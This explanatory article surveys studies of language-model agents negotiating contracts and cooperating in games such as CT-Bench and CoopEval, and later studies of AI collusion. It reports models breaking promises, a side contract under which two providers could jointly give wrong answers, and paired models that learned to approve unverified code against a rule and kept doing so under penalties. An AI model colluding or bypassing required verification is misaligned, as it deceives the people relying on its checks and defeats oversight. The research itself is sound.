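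In the simulations, Haupt and colleagues fixed the form of the contract and the agents bargained over its size. The agents first practised under randomly drawn contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept. This follows the order of backward induction, because an agent must know how the game will go under a contract before it can judge that contract. With contracts, the agents learned to cooperate in single-move games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and in longer simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

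### A board game with promises that players can break

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can negotiate in words, so nobody has to fix the form of their contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a board game called CT-Bench.

Two players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Those two corners are green, and the other squares are split evenly between red and blue. Each player has 14 chips of their own colour and two green ones, and must give up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and one who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six steps, so their combined score can be at most 140.

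The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other. On 20, both players can reach the goal alone. On another 20, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips. They can only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later steps, and they may refuse when the time comes. Helping a partner take a step uses up a chip worth 5 points, so a selfish player who no longer needs the partner should refuse. The partner can foresee this and has no reason to help first, so by backward induction the exchange never starts.

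Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate one of these contracts:

- Under coded trades, they agree who will pay for which squares. A program transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
- Under natural-language trades, they make the same kind of agreement but nobody turns it into code. Another language model, the judge, reads the whole conversation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
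- Under coded points, they agree how many points, from 0 to 20, each will pay the other on reaching the goal.

In theory, coded points can also make promises credible. If Blue owes Red more than 5 points on arrival, Red gains by paying for the last step Blue needs.

### What the contracts changed

Each model played against a copy of itself, with instructions to care only about its own score. These figures come from six models that are all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

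| Average over six models | No contract | Coded trades | Natural-language trades | Coded points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Games in which both reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Promises broken | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |
| Negotiations that produced a contract | – | 80% | 87% | 92% |
| Boards where only Blue needs help: both beat their solo score | 0% | 6% | 9% | 10% |

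Only coded trades clearly helped, mostly by replacing promises. Players made 38 per cent fewer promises but broke those they made almost as often as before. In another version of the game, where players swap chips on the spot and so have no promises to break, coded trades raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 per cent of the maximum. This suggests that much of their value comes from the commitment they provide.

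The effect also depended on the board. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with coded trades and 46 per cent with natural-language trades. On boards where only Blue needed help, coded trades raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to Red's. Red rarely got a better deal from its stronger position, and the two often agreed to cover the same number of squares for each other.

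The models that gained most were those that cooperated least on their own:

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both reached the goal, no contract | Both reached the goal, coded trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% |

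When Wyse and colleagues paired different models on boards where each player needed the other, Qwen-3-30B took advantage of GPT-4.1. When Qwen-3-30B moved first and there was no contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With coded trades, which the models could not break, the averages were 65.2 and 48.5, so even Qwen-3-30B did better.

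Coded points hardly helped GPT-4.1 in that pairing, where it scored 3.9. A large enough payment works as well on a rational player as removing the option to refuse, but the payments did not work as well on these models, perhaps because a payment at the end of the game affects a player's choice only if the player looks that far ahead. The payments may also have been too small. On boards where only Blue needed help, 39 per cent of points contracts paid just one of the players, and a player who is owed nothing for the partner's arrival has no new reason to help.

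### Misread boards and the judge

The negotiations also went wrong in ways that equilibrium analysis leaves out. In one published exchange between two copies of GPT-4.1, neither player could reach the goal alone. Blue misread the board, claimed that it could take a longer route, and threatened to finish alone unless Red improved its offer. The threat was not credible, because carrying it out would have left Blue with zero. Red's prompt included the best route for each player and the chips it required, but Red also misread the board, agreed that Blue did not need its help, and made a better offer.

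Red had also offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue noticed that mistake, but a program would have enforced the term as written.

The terms also depend on what the players know about each other. On boards where only Blue needed help, GPT-4.1 playing Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position, chips and best route, and 5.1 when they could not.

The judge was a copy of Qwen-3-235B, which was also one of the models playing. It approved 1,155 moves as covered by an agreement, and three of those approvals were wrong, each because it confused a square with one nearby. An enforcer with so few errors would barely change the deposits needed in the trust game. But this count leaves out moves that the judge wrongly refused, and Wyse and colleagues leave players with deliberately misaligned aims to future work. Such a player might word an agreement so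 that the judge misreads it.

Judge errors therefore do not explain the poor results of natural-language trades. The agreements covered about 2.6 squares per game, the same as coded trades, although the players needed four chips from each other. Under natural-language trades, players treated this incomplete agreement as if it were enough. They proposed half as many further promises as under coded trades and made up less of the difference. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under coded trades.

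### Contracts compared with other ways to cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models simpler games and compared contracts with other arrangements. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game with simultaneous moves, a three-player public-goods game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and had every combination of models play.

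Each player proposed a contract, which was a set of payments that depended on the players' actions. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning one took effect only if everyone accepted it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 1.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. A player facing a defector gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

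In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that score best gradually take over the population.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After the best scorers take over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of their past play | 32% | – |
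| New partners, with a record of their past partners' play too | 23% | – |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any of these arrangements, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Reputation worked less well than repeated play with one partner. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people gave more when generosity was indirect.

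Some models benefited more from contracts than others. Gemini without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the cooperative payoff, while Claude earned 56 per cent. A model can earn more than 100 per cent because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

The models usually needed only one good proposal. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and for every model except Claude only between half and two thirds of proposals succeeded. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B solved an easier coordination game under every arrangement except contracts, perhaps because contracts gave them more to reason about.

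Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the arrangements except the shorter reputation record can support cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if repeated play is likely enough to continue. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. In their voting procedure, a player who expects the others to reject every contract loses nothing by rejecting them too. Haupt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it rules out inefficient equilibria.

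In CoopEval, contracts closed almost four fifths of the gap between the average payoff without them and the payoff from full cooperation. In CT-Bench, coded trades closed about half of the gap to the maximum score. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the games also require different skills. A CoopEval contract changes a small table of payoffs, with immediate consequences, whereas agents writing a CT-Bench contract have to anticipate both players' routes, and omitting a single square can leave a player stranded.

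### Contracts that cheat an outsider

Neither benchmark includes anyone who could lose from a contract without having a say in it. CT-Bench has only two players, and only the three players share CoopEval's public good. A contract that raises the players' total payoff therefore counts as a success, but an agent could use the same skill to harm an outsider. The client's contract deliberately puts the two cloud providers in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the providers choose only between the correct answer and an agreed wrong one, and sign a side contract under which a provider who alone answers correctly must pay the other. A payment above 9 makes joint cheating an equilibrium, and one above 44 makes it the only equilibrium. An agent that can write a good contract for CoopEval could probably write this side contract too. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion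 and recommend using them with caution.

No published experiment appears to have let AI agents enforce collusion with binding payments while also rewarding them for reporting it. The closest is a system by Liu and colleagues for robots controlled by language models, in which a robot that reports collusion pays a deposit. The robot loses the deposit if the report is false and gets it back with a reward if the report is true. Liu and colleagues recognise that colluders could demand collateral from each member and take it from anyone who reports. In simulations and with real robots, the rewards led colluders to defect, and the system performed about as well as without collusion. The abstract gives no separate result for colluders who had put up collateral.

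Their main protection against retaliation is anonymity. Messages are encrypted, and the signature on a report shows only that some member of a group made it. Colluders would be unable to single out the reporter, but they could still use a retaliation contract like that of Kelkar and colleagues, which punishes every member.

Other studies look at collusion without contracts, where it can be hard to tell whether anything enforces the collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone do not show that pricing agents have formed a cartel. If one member of a cartel undercut the others, they would cut their own prices to make the undercutting unprofitable, but agents that have simply misread their market might not respond at all. This difference affects which remedy can work, because rewarding agents for betraying a cartel can break it up but cannot correct a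 misreading.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on remedies designed for people, including leniency programmes and legal protection for whistleblowers. These remedies work only if agents respond to changes in their incentives.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of language models check each other's computer code under a rule that allowed them to approve it only after reading a complete log. The logs were always too long for the messages they could send, so the rule required them to reject everything. But they earned 10 points whenever their verdict was right, and the code was usually correct, so many pairs learned to approve it without the log. This is a mild form of collusion, since no pair could have approved anything without breaking the rule. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and continued each pair under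 different conditions.

| Share of rounds in which both approved unverified work | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
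| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the penalty, approving correct work earns 10 − 10 = 0, the same as wrongly rejecting it. Approving faulty work loses 10 points, while rejecting it earns 10. Rejecting is therefore never worse than approving, yet two of the models barely changed their behavior even after a message explained the penalty. Human players in the study by Charness and colleagues also responded weakly to payments that only just removed a temptation, so a larger penalty might have worked better.

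Agents like these might ignore a reward for reporting a partner, and their partners might not need a deposit to keep them loyal. The agents' behaviour came from memory. When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair with a fresh copy and stopped the reward, the newcomer always refused unverified work, while the remaining agent still approved it in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, many newcomers learned to approve unverified work too.

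Letting the agents send complete logs removed the cause of the problem and worked better than the penalty. The colluding models read the logs and approved only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty.
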